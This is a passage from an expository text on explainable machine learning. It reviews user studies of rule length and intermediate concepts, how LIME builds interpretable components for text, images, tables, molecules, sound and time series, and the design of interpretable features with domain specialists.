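Comparing the six seconds added by an idea with the one second added by a line is somewhat unfair. Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that participants needed every intermediate idea to reach the answer, so the six seconds measure an extra step of reasoning. In the experiments on size, each relevant condition appeared three times however many lines there were. A longer set therefore mostly gave people more lines to skip, and the one second is closer to the time it takes to scan past an irrelevant line. An extra line that affected the answer would probably add more time.

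None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants probably took longer on harder tasks instead of making more mistakes. When the researchers set time limits in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply because people guessed as the time ran out. A doctor with two minutes for each patient might therefore make more mistakes with a complex set of rules.

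The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on size, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to work out what the rules would have recommended if something had been different (a counterfactual question) than to work out what they did recommend (a simulation question). The odds of answering correctly were also lower for counterfactual questions, at about a quarter of the odds for simulation questions with medicines and a fifth with meals. Patients and rejected applicants often want the answer to a counterfactual question.

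### A mismatch between the text and the table

The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about where length mattered. According to the text, extra lines and extra items slowed people significantly only in the experiments on meals, but the table indicates that this happened in the experiments on medicines instead.

The researchers tested 66 effects, and with that many tests a few would look significant by chance. They therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving about 0.00076. In the table, the p-values for extra lines are about 0.00001 for medicines and 0.003 for meals. For extra items, they are 0.00007 for medicines and 0.04 for meals. Only the p-values for medicines are below the corrected threshold.

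The same reversal occurs elsewhere. For example, according to the text, people rated unnamed ideas as easier than named ones only in the experiments on meals, but in the table this result is significant only for medicines. The reversal is so consistent that the researchers probably swapped the names of the two domains in either the text or the table. The longer version of the paper contains the same discrepancy.

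The main findings hold whichever version is right. Intermediate ideas slowed people significantly in both domains, as did naming those ideas, while repetition had no significant effect in either. The estimates for length are also close, at 1.0 and 1.2 seconds a line. But because the versions don't match, these papers can't be used to argue that length matters only when a decision seems risky, or only when it seems trivial.

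### Naming an idea or spelling it out

People were faster when the rules repeated the full conditions each time than when a name stood for them, even though the repetition made the lines longer. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help, because a name shortens the rule and replaces several conditions with one item to remember.

One likely reason is that participants never had the chance to learn the names. Each question was about a new alien, the researchers shuffled the terms between questions to prevent memorisation, and each name appeared only twice in a set of rules. People had to find each name's definition, work out whether it applied, and then use the result in the rule. Smith's volunteers had similar trouble with their newly learned code for binary digits.

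The result is therefore a reason not to coin a term for a single explanation, but it gives little reason to avoid terms that readers already know. A doctor doesn't need to look up "anaemia", and replacing it with a list of blood values would slow them down. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ute Schmid and colleagues, in which recognisable intermediate ideas sometimes helped people simulate a program faster. Lage's team suggests repeating its own experiment with more familiar ideas and with names that appear more often.

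### Lay workers and different outcomes

More than half of the people Lage and colleagues recruited did not qualify for the analysis. Those who remained could already handle rules containing "and" and "or", and about 63% had at least a bachelor's degree. The general public would probably find the rules harder than the times in the table suggest, while specialists who use the same rules every day may find them easier.

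Payment may also have affected the results. The alien experiments paid $3 for a session that took about 19 minutes on average, so people who worked faster earned more per hour. The experiments with flats paid a fixed sum between $1 and $2.50, with no bonus for a good estimate. A real buyer has far more reason to notice an absurd price. Buyers and doctors also know more about their subject, but they may be short of time, and neither set of experiments shows the net effect of these differences.

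The alien experiments can measure how well people apply rules, but not whether they notice that a rule is wrong, because nobody knows what an alien ought to eat. The experiments with flats can measure both, as well as whether people end up with a better estimate. In those experiments, the visible two-feature model was easier to simulate, but it didn't change how people used its ordinary predictions, and it made them worse at correcting a large error. A designer who shortens a set of rules because of the alien experiments can expect people to apply it faster, but would need a separate test to find out whether they also make better decisions. Lage and colleagues leave for future work how their tasks relate to finding errors and deciding whether to trust a model.

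### Completeness against brevity

Some studies have found advantages in longer explanations. According to Lage and colleagues, Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson reported in 2011 that people can sometimes find larger models more understandable. Lage and colleagues say it is unclear whether conflicts between studies come from different definitions of interpretability, types of model, or tasks and domains.

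Different definitions of "understandable" could account for much of the disagreement about model length. A person judging whether a model is understandable may ask whether it makes sense, and a very short model can seem to leave out things that obviously matter. For example, a house-price model that ignores the number of bedrooms is hard to believe, even though its output is quick to calculate. A person who has to calculate that output will still prefer the shorter model.

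In 2013, Todd Kulesza and colleagues studied two properties of explanations that people often confuse, soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers everything the system does. A list of the ten largest weights in a model with 10,000 weights can be sound and still cover very little. They varied both properties in explanations of a recommendation system and found that completeness mattered more for building an accurate picture of how the system worked. People lost trust when soundness was too low. The study was qualitative, so it didn't measure the effect of completeness in seconds or errors.

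These findings needn't contradict the experiments about aliens. Someone who uses the same recommendation system for months can learn a long explanation gradually and use it many times. Lage's participants saw a new set of rules with every question, so anything beyond what that question required was extra work. The longer explanation also did better in COGAM's tests when people could look back at it.

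Adrian Bussone and colleagues found in 2015 that overly detailed explanations from a clinical decision-support system increased users' trust but led them to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust. Busy clinicians may take the amount of detail as a sign of quality, even when it doesn't make the advice any better.

### Feeling that one understands

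Asking people whether an explanation is clear takes much less effort than testing what they learned from it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) asked people to rate explanations and also tested whether the explanations helped them predict a model's output, including its output after a change to the input. The ratings did not appear to predict how much an explanation helped with changed inputs. People gave some of their highest ratings to explanations that combined several methods, but these explanations did not clearly improve their predictions for either of the two kinds of data tested.

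In the first experiment on flats, participants with the visible two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than those with the hidden eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow the predictions more closely. The second experiment did not reproduce this difference in confidence.

Ratings were more informative in the alien experiments. People rated questions as harder when the rules had more lines, more items or more intermediate ideas, the same changes that slowed them down. This is probably because they were rating a task they had just completed. People can tell how much effort a task took, but they seem to be much worse at judging whether they have learned how a model behaves, because reading a plausible explanation doesn't show them what they have misunderstood. Pay may also partly explain why the difficulty ratings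 matched response times, since slow questions lowered participants' hourly earnings.

Technical training doesn't remove the problem. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists placed too much trust in two common tools, SHAP and a package for fitting generalised additive models, and misused them. SHAP's numbers are easy to misread. Someone might take the small positive contribution of "bad" in "This is not bad" as the word's general effect. They would feel they understood the model, and would discover the mistake only if they had to predict its output for another sentence.

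## Building components from text, images, tables and other data

The flats and the aliens had features that people could already understand, such as the number of bathrooms or the weather. Photographs, recordings and many other kinds of data don't come divided into such features, so someone has to choose the components of an explanation and, for LIME and similar methods, a way to switch each one off. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, examine both choices for text, images and tables. They argue that researchers often accept the defaults without much thought, and that a poor choice can ruin an explanation.

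In LIME's lists of ones and zeros, it is harder to decide what a 0 should stand for with images than with text. A text classifier can process a sentence after a word is removed, but an image classifier can't process a photograph with missing pixels.

### Words, stems and phrases

The simplest components of a text are its individual words. Software can also reduce words to their stems, so that "cough", "coughs" and "coughing" become one component, or group words into phrases such as "not bad". Stems shorten the explanation but discard distinctions that may matter. If a note records that a patient coughed last month and is coughing today, both facts end up in the same component.

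Sokol and Flach consider text the easiest kind of data because a word can be switched off by deleting it, and most text classifiers accept inputs of any length. They add that software can highlight each word in green or red, so readers see the words in context.

Single-word components leave out word order and the information that words carry together. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same components. LIME deletes words but never rearranges them, so its explanation can't show whether the order mattered to the model.

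Deletion can also produce unnatural sentences. Removing "denies" from the clinical note "Patient denies fever but reports chills" leaves "Patient fever but reports chills". The model's score may then change because the patient now seems to have a fever, or because the sentence is unlike anything in the training data. The weight on "denies" mixes these two effects. Deleting the whole phrase "denies fever but" avoids the problem, because "Patient reports chills" is a normal sentence.

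Developers often drop very common words and punctuation before they create the components. This makes the explanation shorter, but the standard lists of words to drop may include "no" and "not". If these words have no component, the explanation can't show that the model relies on them. Sokol and Flach did not test any of these choices experimentally, because they thought a narrow study would not be informative when text can be prepared in so many ways.

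### Painting over parts of an image

For images, LIME's components are regions of similar pixels, known as superpixels. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so LIME has to paint over a region instead of deleting it. Ribeiro and colleagues described greying regions out, but Sokol and Flach say LIME fills each region with the average colour of its own pixels.

In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) took a photograph of a husky in snow, which a classifier had labelled "Eskimo dog", painted over every region except one, and ran the classifier again. Their 2024 paper repeats the test with slightly different results and adds a version with random colours.

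| Photograph given to the classifier | Probability of "Eskimo dog", 2020 | Probability of "Eskimo dog", 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 83% | 84% |
| All regions but one in their own average colour | 77% | 78% |
| All regions but one in random colours | not reported | 56% |
| All regions but one in black | 9% | 15% |

The photograph in the 2024 test had 11 regions. Painting ten of them in their average colours lowered the probability by six points, while painting the same ten black lowered it by 69. An explanation based on average colours would probably give these regions small weights, so a reader could conclude that the classifier hardly used them.

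Filling each region with its average colour turns the photograph into a coarse mosaic. The snow stays white because averaging doesn't change a region of uniform colour. The dog's outline also stays visible wherever the regions follow it, because the regions on either side have different colours. Random colours hide the snow but still leave outlines, which fits the intermediate result of 56%.

To see whether this happens generally, Sokol and Flach painted over random regions in photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, using 11 colour schemes, and measured the squared change in the classifier's probability. For the husky, this would be 0.06² ≈ 0.004 with average colours and 0.69² ≈ 0.48 with black. Average colours removed less information than any other scheme. Plain colours such as black, white and red gave nearly identical results.

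The researchers also divided the photographs into different numbers of regions, from 5 to 40. Average colours worked even less well with more regions, because a small region tends to be more uniform, so its average is closer to the original pixels. If each region were a single pixel, painting it in its average colour would change nothing. Using average colours for a more detailed explanation therefore removes regions less effectively. With the other schemes, the number of regions made little difference.

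Masking with black lowered the husky score far more than masking with average colours did, but a large change in the output doesn't prove that an explanation is accurate. A photograph covered in black patches may be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may lower its score for that reason alone. The masking colour can also bias the prediction. Sokol and Flach mention that blue may suggest sky or water, and white would hide snow poorly. They recommend testing the colours for each model and collection of images, and sometimes for each photograph.

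They also question the experiment in which LIME's explanations helped students notice that a wolf classifier relied on snow. Off-white patches still look like snow, so explanations made with average colours would probably understate its importance. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained the classifier to rely on snow, so the objection doesn't cast doubt on that. It matters more for a developer who uses average colours to look for an unknown fault, because these colours are least able to remove a plain background.

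### Regions that match objects

Superpixel algorithms group pixels by colour and edges, so the regions they produce often don't match whole objects. A husky's white chest may share a region with the snow behind it, while its dark back forms a separate region. Semantic segmentation instead groups pixels by what they show, so "dog" and "snow" each become one component, even if the dog divides the snow into two areas. Readers then have fewer components to consider, and each has a name.

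Sokol and Flach report that semantic segments, or regions drawn by the user, appear to give better results than edge-based ones but are harder to produce automatically. Using whole objects as components also has drawbacks. If a dog is a single component, the explanation can't show whether the classifier used its ears or its fur. Segmentation software may also have no category for what the classifier actually used, such as a photographer's watermark.

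Regions that match objects allow more natural kinds of removal. Software could replace the dog with another object or with the expected background. Sokol and Flach find both methods intuitive but difficult to automate. Neither makes much sense for a superpixel that contains half a chest and some snow.

The mismatch is worse on scanned documents, where most pixels are black or white and colour reveals little about the layout. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to sort scans into 16 types and used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared two superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with plain grids and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the writing.

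The researchers ran LIME repeatedly and scored how consistently it ranked the regions, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. They also measured how much of the variation in the network's output the surrogate model accounted for. In a third test, they hid regions in order of importance, which should lower the network's score quickly if LIME has ranked them well. Finally, they restored the regions in the same order, which should raise the score quickly.

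| Regions | Consistency | Variation accounted for | Average score while hiding regions (lower is better) | Average score while restoring regions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Grid of 4 × 4 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| Text boxes with a 30 × 10 grid around them | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

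Text boxes did better than both kinds of superpixels on every measure. The 4 × 4 grid also beat the superpixels on three of the four measures, even though it ignores the content of the page. Part of the benefit probably comes from having few components, since LIME has only 16 weights to estimate for such a grid. This would also explain why the explanations became much less consistent when a fine grid around the text boxes added many components. Even with text boxes alone, the surrogate accounted for only a little over half of the variation in the network's output.

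Text boxes also helped reveal a fault in the network, which had learned to use the identification codes on many of the scans as a shortcut to the type of document. Telnoff and colleagues found that explanations based on superpixels often obscured this shortcut. A person can recognise a highlighted code when the region contains all of it, but may not when the region contains only part of it and some of the margin.

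### Sorting table columns into bins

Many tables have columns that people can already read, such as age or temperature, but LIME still has to turn each value into a component that is either present or absent. Sokol and Flach describe the most literal option, in which a component means "has exactly this value". If a food contains 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams, foods with 0 grams and 100 grams would both count as lacking the component, whereas a person would simply think of the original food as high in sugar.

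The usual solution is to cut each numerical column into ranges, called bins. A component is 1 if a value falls in the same bin as the case being explained and 0 otherwise. To switch the component off, the software moves the value to a different bin. By default, LIME makes four bins per column, each holding a quarter of the training data.

Suppose a flu model uses only temperature and age, and each column has three bins. With invented numbers, the model gives these scores:

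| | Under 18 | 18 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 37.5 °C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 37.5 to 39 °C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Above 39 °C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

A 40-year-old with a temperature of 38.2 °C gets a score of 0.4. In an explanation of this prediction, the nine combinations of bins reduce to four combinations of ones and zeros:

| Temperature component | Age component | Scores with this code |
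|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6, 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1, 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 |

An adult with no fever and an adult with a very high fever now have the same code, although the original model outputs 0.1 for the first and 0.7 for the second. A surrogate model that uses only these codes can't tell them apart.

If LIME samples all nine combinations equally often, the weight on temperature is the average score in the middle row minus the average in the other two rows. Both averages are 0.5, so the weight is 0. The weight on age is 0.4 − 0.55 = −0.15, and the explanation is

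0.55 (baseline) + 0.00 (temperature 37.5 to 39 °C) − 0.15 (age 18 to 64) = 0.40

The total matches the model's score exactly, but temperature appears irrelevant even though moving from its lowest bin to its highest raises the score by 0.6 at any age. Age never changes the score by more than 0.2. The zero correctly shows only that a score in the middle temperature bin does not differ from the average score in the other bins, but few doctors would read it that way.

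The weight also depends on which patients are in the sample. With twice as many very high temperatures as low ones, the average outside the middle row would be 0.6 and the weight on temperature would be −0.10. With the reverse ratio, the weight would be +0.10. Sokol and Flach derive a general formula for this effect and warn that someone could manipulate an explanation by changing the sample, without changing the model or the bins.

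### Explanations that depend only on the bins

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, prove a stronger result about LIME's default method for numerical columns. To create an altered case, LIME picks a bin at random for each column, then draws a value from a bell curve fitted to the training data in that bin and cut off at the bin's edges. It records a 1 for each column where the bin is the same as in the original case, and a 0 for the others. None of these steps uses the original case's exact values. The weight LIME gives to each altered case doesn't use them either, because it depends only on the number of 0s.

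Two cases in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from random variation in the sample. A patient with a temperature of 37.6 °C and one of the same age with 38.9 °C would get identical reasons, even if a real model gave them very different scores. A third patient with 39.1 °C could get quite different reasons from the second, despite having almost the same temperature. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed on a model trained on wine data that new cases from the same bins got indistinguishable explanations.

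They also found that the number of bins can make a real influence disappear. For a linear model, the weight in the explanation is the model's own weight for that column multiplied by

the average difference between the mean of the case's bin and the means of the other bins.

Suppose a column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the model's weight is 1, and the case has a value of 1. With four bins, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The case is in the third bin, and subtracting each of the other means from that bin's mean gives 10, 5 and −5, which average 3.33. With five bins, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The case is in the middle bin, and the differences of 8, 4, −4 and −8 average zero. In an experiment with ten such columns, using five bins instead of four moved all ten of the explanation's weights close to zero, although the model and the case stayed the same.

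They prove that a column the model doesn't use gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. A weight clearly different from zero is therefore good evidence that the model uses the column, but a weight near zero is poor evidence that it doesn't.

LIME also draws each column's value separately, so the altered cases ignore any relationship between columns. Patients very rarely have high haemoglobin and low haematocrit, but LIME will create many who do. The model's scores for these patients affect the explanation as much as its scores for realistic patients with the same number of changed components.

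### Letting a decision tree choose the cuts

Splitting a feature into bins that hold equal shares of the data ignores the model's predictions. If most patients have normal temperatures, all the cuts might fall between 36 and 37.5 °C, with every feverish patient in one bin. Sokol and Flach propose using a decision tree to put the cuts where the predictions change.

A tree can choose its cuts using Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the predictions in a group are. For a yes-or-no prediction with a share p of yeses, it equals

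p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

If the model predicts flu for eight of ten patients in a group, the impurity is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and it falls to 0 if the model predicts flu for all ten. The tree-building algorithm chooses the cut that lowers the average impurity most, divides the patients there, and repeats this within each group.

Sokol and Flach compared trees with quartile bins on four public data sets and found that trees needed far fewer groups to reach the same uniformity. On Boston house prices, a tree with 80 groups did better than quartile bins with 441. On a diabetes data set, the figures were 224 and 428.

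This comparison favours the trees because they are trained to reduce the same kind of measure that the researchers used to score them, and the figures above are scores on the training data. The researchers also used the true outcomes instead of any model's predictions, although they argue that this doesn't affect the result. Nobody tested whether people found the groups easier to understand. A tree with 80 groups is too long to take in at once, although each prediction uses only some of its cuts.

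Trees can also avoid encoding both low and high temperatures as zero. Sokol and Flach therefore suggest using the tree itself as the surrogate model. In the flu example, the tree could give a score of 0.4 for the 40-year-old and show that the score would be 0.7 with a temperature above 39 °C. But the procedure does not ensure that the cuts are meaningful. A tree might divide patients at 38.37 °C, a threshold no doctor would recognise.

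### Parts of molecules

Chemists can describe a molecule as a set of substructures, small arrangements of atoms and bonds. *Mapping chemical performance on molecular structures using locally interpretable explanations* (Whitmore, George and Hudson, 2016) uses substructures to explain a model that sorts possible biofuels by octane number. A fuel with a high octane number is less likely to ignite too early in an engine.

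The original model relied mostly on properties such as boiling point and vapour pressure. These have names, but a chemist designing a better fuel can't change them directly. The chemist may be able to change a bond, so the researchers trained a new model using only substructures. They started with 881 from a public database and kept the 131 that varied among their 148 training compounds. Switching to these more readable components lowered average accuracy from 87.8% to 83.4%.

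Whitmore and colleagues then ran LIME on 16 compounds and used the weights to colour each drawing, with red for substructures that pointed to a high octane number and blue for those that pointed to a low one. Myrcene, which has a measured octane number of 82.5, had red double bonds at its ends and blue single bonds in the middle. They suggested that a chemist could raise the number by creating double bonds in the middle.

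Another compound in the same study gives a reason to doubt this advice. Ocimene has many double bonds, so its explanation pointed to a high octane number, but its measured number is only 72.9. Eucalyptol showed the opposite error: its many single bonds pointed to a low number, but its measured number is 99.2. The researchers concluded that the model gave too much importance to the difference between single and double bonds. The drawings made this fault easy to see, but a chemist who looked only at the drawing for myrcene might have followed the advice.

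The model takes a list of ones and zeros, so LIME can switch a substructure off by changing its entry. The changed list may not describe any possible molecule. For example, LIME can switch off the component for carbon double bonds but keep the component for a chain of carbon atoms that begins with a double bond. Overlapping substructures also make the colours harder to interpret, because the colour of a bond can combine the weights of several components.

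### Sounds and series of measurements

Sound has one advantage over images because sounds add together. Suppose a singer contributes 0.30 to a recording's signal at one instant, a piano −0.10 and drums 0.20. The signal is then 0.40, and removing the singer leaves exactly 0.10. If an explanation method has the separate tracks, it can use each instrument as a component and remove it without changing the others.

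Usually only the finished recording is available, so software has to estimate the separate sources. If the singer's true contribution is 0.30 and the software estimates 0.24, subtracting the estimate leaves 0.06, a fifth of the voice. A model that detects singing may still respond to what remains, much as the image classifier still recognised the husky in the mosaic.

The method can also divide each source by time. A ten-second clip with three sources, each split into five two-second stretches, has 15 components, such as "voice, seconds 4 to 6". A reader can listen to the components with the largest weights and judge whether they make sense.

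Another option is to cut a spectrogram, a picture of a sound with time along one side and frequency along the other, into rectangular patches and use these as components. The software removes a component by silencing its patch. This doesn't require separating the sound into its sources, but a single note usually covers several patches. For example, a sung note at 220 hertz also has overtones at 440, 660 and higher frequencies. If the software silences only the patch around 220 hertz, people can usually still hear the same pitch from the overtones. A component such as "400 to 500 hertz, seconds 4 to 6" will also mean little to anyone who doesn't work with sound.

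Garreau and von Luxburg mention that Mishra and colleagues adapted LIME to time series, which are measurements taken in order, in 2017. The natural components are segments of the series. Suppose a patient's heart rate over eight hours is 70, 72, 71, 110, 112, 111, 72 and 70 beats per minute, and a model predicts that the patient will get worse. To find out whether the three high readings caused the prediction, the software has to replace them with something:

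| Replacement | New readings | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | A patient whose heart has stopped |
| The segment's own average | 111, 111, 111 | Almost the same episode |
| The average of the whole series | 86, 86, 86 | A milder episode |
| A straight line between the neighbouring readings | 71.25, 71.5, 71.75 | A patient with no episode |

The segment's weight could depend on which replacement is used. The straight line suits a doctor who wants to know what the episode contributed, but it would look unnatural in a signal that normally varies constantly, such as a recording of brain activity. The segments must also fit the event. If each covered two hours, the first high reading would share a component with a normal one, and the episode would be split across two components.

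A shapelet is a short pattern that can occur anywhere in a series. The component is 1 if some stretch of the series is close enough to the pattern. For example, the pattern 70, 110, 110 represents a sudden rise. The software compares it with every run of three readings and adds up the squared differences to get a distance for each run. The closest run is 71, 110, 112, with a distance of 1² + 0² + 2² = 5, while the next closest has a distance of 1,525. If the limit is 100, the component is 1.

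The "sudden rise" component means the same thing whether a patient's heart rate rose at midnight or noon, whereas "hours 4 to 6" may mean something different for each patient. But a single 1 for "sudden rise" doesn't show when the rise happened or how many there were. Removing a shapelet, such as this rise, is also harder than removing a segment, because the software could flatten the rise or make it more gradual, and the model may respond differently to each.

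The table compares the usual components for each kind of data.

| Data | Component | How software removes it | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Word, stem or phrase | Deletes it | Ignores word order and can leave unnatural sentences |
| Image | Superpixel or semantic segment | Paints over it | Can leave the content recognisable or add misleading colours |
| Scanned document | Text box or grid square | Paints over it | Many small regions make the explanation unstable |
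| Table | Same bin as the case | Moves the value to another bin | Treats low and high values as the same zero |
| Molecule | Substructure | Changes its entry from 1 to 0 | Can describe a molecule that can't exist |
| Sound | Separated source or time-frequency patch | Subtracts or silences it | Leaves traces of the source or its overtones |
| Time series | Segment | Replaces the readings | The result depends on the replacement |
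| Time series | Shapelet | Alters every stretch that matches | Loses the time and number of occurrences |

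## Designing features with the specialists who will read them

Software can divide a photograph into regions or a column of data into bins, but it can't determine which pieces a doctor or social worker would recognise. Zytek and colleagues argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that a model is only as interpretable as its features, because every explanation refers to them.

The features limit how well people can understand a model, but familiar features don't guarantee understanding, since a large neural network with only ten of them may still combine them in ways nobody can follow. The evidence for this limit comes from five projects with social workers, online teachers, security analysts, doctors and satellite operators. In every project, confusion about the features was a major obstacle to using the model.

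The researchers also searched 19 leading conferences and journals for papers that mention interpretable features and found 106. Only 30 gave even a brief definition, and only one ran a user study to measure how interpretable features were. The study's 35 participants read each feature's formula and calculated its value from new data.

### The properties of a feature

Zytek and colleagues divide "interpretable" into several properties, because a feature can have some and lack others. They illustrate most of these properties with the imagined model of a car's top speed, whose inputs include the unreadable feature x12.

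| Property | A feature has it if | Car feature that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Users know the words and codes in its name | x12 |
| Human-worded | Its wording is the most natural one for users | "Colour is blue: TRUE" |
| Understandable | It refers to something real that users can reason about | Normalised horsepower |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to connect it with the outcome | Colour |
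| Abstract concept | It combines several measurements into one familiar idea | Horsepower |
| Trackable | Users can find the raw data behind it | Quality |
| Simulatable | Users can recalculate it from the raw data | Yearly miles travelled |
| Predictive | It correlates with the outcome | Colour |
| Model-ready | It has the exact form that the model expects | Horsepower |

The feature properties that help the model often conflict with those that help the reader. A driver knows what 150 horsepower means, but this model takes normalised values, which give a car's position relative to other cars. The driver can't interpret a normalised horsepower of 0.8 without knowing how the developer rescaled it. Many models also can't accept the word "blue", so the developer replaces the colour column with a yes-or-no column for each colour, a step called one-hot encoding. "Colour is blue: TRUE" is still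 readable, but it isn't how people normally describe a car.

A car's colour could predict its speed if the fast cars in the training data happened to be red. Colour still wouldn't be a meaningful feature, because users would have no reason to expect a red car to be faster. Users also sometimes expect a feature to matter when it has no predictive value.

"Quality", a rating calculated from other features, is the most convenient feature for the reader but also the hardest to check. Users can't trace or recalculate it, though it has all the other properties in the table. "Yearly miles travelled" is easier to trace, but it could mean a total, an average or a trend. Calling it "total miles travelled per year" removes the ambiguity.

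The researchers assigned these properties by judgment, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they don't count "colour is blue" as understandable, although anyone can picture a blue car.

### Screening reports of child abuse

The model that scores reports of child abuse shows why plain wording isn't enough. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors who decide which reports to investigate in a Colorado county. A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless investigation.

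The model was a Lasso regression with 461 features. Its risk score reflected how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years.

The researchers first watched the screeners work without the model. Teams spent five to ten minutes on each case, much of it weighing "risk factors" against "protective factors". Three teams then each reviewed seven to nine past reports with the model's score. They tended to ignore the score when it disagreed with their own view, and one team wished they knew how the model calculated it.

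The resulting tool, Sibyl, used SHAP to show how much each feature raised or lowered a child's score. It also let users try out changes to a case and see how the model worked in general. Twelve data scientists and social scientists tested it first, followed by 13 screeners. Each person saw descriptions of real reports with the names changed. For privacy, the researchers paired these with artificial feature values.

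The screeners marked the list of contributions as helpful in 91.8% of their 73 case reviews. They marked the display for trying out changes as helpful in 16.4%, and never chose the general ranking of the model's features. But the same list also caused much of the confusion:

- The model had one feature for the child's age and separate yes-or-no features for age bands, so an age band could have a large contribution while age itself had almost none. The researchers combined them into one line and added up the contributions.
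- Screeners found true-or-false statements such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE" hard to interpret. The final version contains only true statements, such as "child does not have siblings".
- Many of the factors had almost no weight, so the final version shows only ten unless the user asks for the rest.

The researchers also relabelled positive and negative contributions with the screeners' own terms, "risk" and "protective", because a positive contribution here meant more danger to the child.

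New wording couldn't fix every problem. One feature recorded that both parents' dates of birth were missing, and the tool showed it as substantially lowering the risk, "which I can't imagine is protective," a screener commented. The feature is easy to understand, but its effect makes no sense to someone who knows about child abuse.

The study doesn't explain the effect, but staff may record fewer details when a report seems minor. Missing dates would then predict low risk in past records without making any child safer, much as asthma predicted survival in the pneumonia model. If staff changed how they filled in forms, the model could start to underestimate some children's risk.

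The study measured what people found helpful and how much they trusted the model. It could not measure whether they made better decisions, because the data was artificial and the feature values had no real outcomes attached. The artificial data may also have reduced trust, since at least one screener noticed discrepancies between a report and the information in the tool.

### When readers want the original records

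Some features summarise too much for their readers. For *VBridge*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with two intensive-care physicians and four cardiology residents at a Chinese children's hospital on models that predict complications after heart surgery. The 2022 paper on interpretable features incorrectly describes these six clinicians as doctors conducting surgery.

During an operation, monitors repeatedly record a patient's pulse and other signals. A model of this kind needs the same number of features for every patient, so software reduced each signal to numbers such as its average, standard deviation and trend. Clinicians rarely think about the standard deviation of a pulse. All six wanted to see the normal range beside such features and to check the original records. One said finding the right records by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes.

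An average can leave out the details a clinician needs to decide between possible causes. In one case, a model predicted a high risk of heart complications for a two-month-old baby whose average lactate during surgery was unusually high. Lactate can build up when the body lacks oxygen. The clinician first suspected the heart-lung machine, which took over at about 3:00 p.m. But the full series of measurements showed that lactate was already high at 3:11, so the rise must have begun earlier. He then noticed a sudden fall in pulse at about 2:30, which he considered a more likely cause.

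Original records can also reveal bad data. In one case, an apparent cardiac arrest turned out to be a faulty sensor.

The evidence that VBridge improves decisions is weak. The clinicians who evaluated it had helped design it, and the study didn't measure their accuracy. One senior physician expected no complications in an 11-month-old patient, but agreed with the model's high-risk prediction after reading the explanation. The case study doesn't report what happened to the patient, so it's unclear whether the explanation corrected or misled the physician.

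Security analysts needed the original data even more. They used a model to find malware that uses a domain generation algorithm. The attacker and the infected computer run the same algorithm, so they produce the same list of domain names. The attacker registers one of the names, and the malware tries each in turn until it gets an answer. This leaves failed requests in the network's logs.

The model used features such as the number of failed requests and how random the domain names looked. Zytek and colleagues found that the log entries were more useful to analysts than these features, because analysts have to investigate specific domains. Kalyan Veeramachaneni, one of the researchers, told MIT News that people still need to see detected attacks in a form they can understand before they can investigate them.

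Much of the difference probably comes from what readers do next. Screeners have a few minutes to decide whether someone else should investigate, so a total of past referrals may be enough. The security analyst does the investigating and so may need more detail. The clinicians wanted both levels of detail, because they found hundreds of separate features hard to explore but sometimes needed to see the measurements behind one of them. VBridge therefore groups the features and lets users open a group, and then the original signal.

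### One record before and after

Many software libraries can convert data into a form that suits a model, but few can convert an explanation back. A record from a public data set on a Colorado forest shows what this involves. It describes a patch of land 30 metres square. Suppose a linear model scores the patch for a certain type of tree cover. The values below are from Zytek and colleagues, but the contributions are invented.

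| Feature as the model receives it | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation, standardised | 0.784 | +0.20 |
| Horizontal distance to water | 450 | −0.05 |
| Vertical distance to water | 56 | +0.02 |
| Light at 9 a.m. | 156 | −0.30 |
| Light at noon | 231 | +0.04 |
| Light at 3 p.m. | 211 | +0.28 |
| Area is Rawah | FALSE | +0.03 |
| Area is Neota | FALSE | −0.01 |
| Area is Comanche Peak | TRUE | +0.10 |
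| Area is Cache la Poudre | FALSE | +0.04 |
| **Total** | | **+0.35** |

The first step is to undo the scaling. A standardised value is a number of standard deviations above or below the average. The patches listed in the paper imply an average elevation of about 2,959 metres and a standard deviation of about 280, so the original value was

2,959 + 0.784 × 280 ≈ 3,179 metres

The contribution stays at +0.20, because changing the unit doesn't change the effect on the score. The explanation can then include the name of the ecological zone, which is subalpine at this elevation. The zone name is more informative to a forester than a bin such as "2,525 to 3,192 metres", which comes from dividing the range into equal widths.

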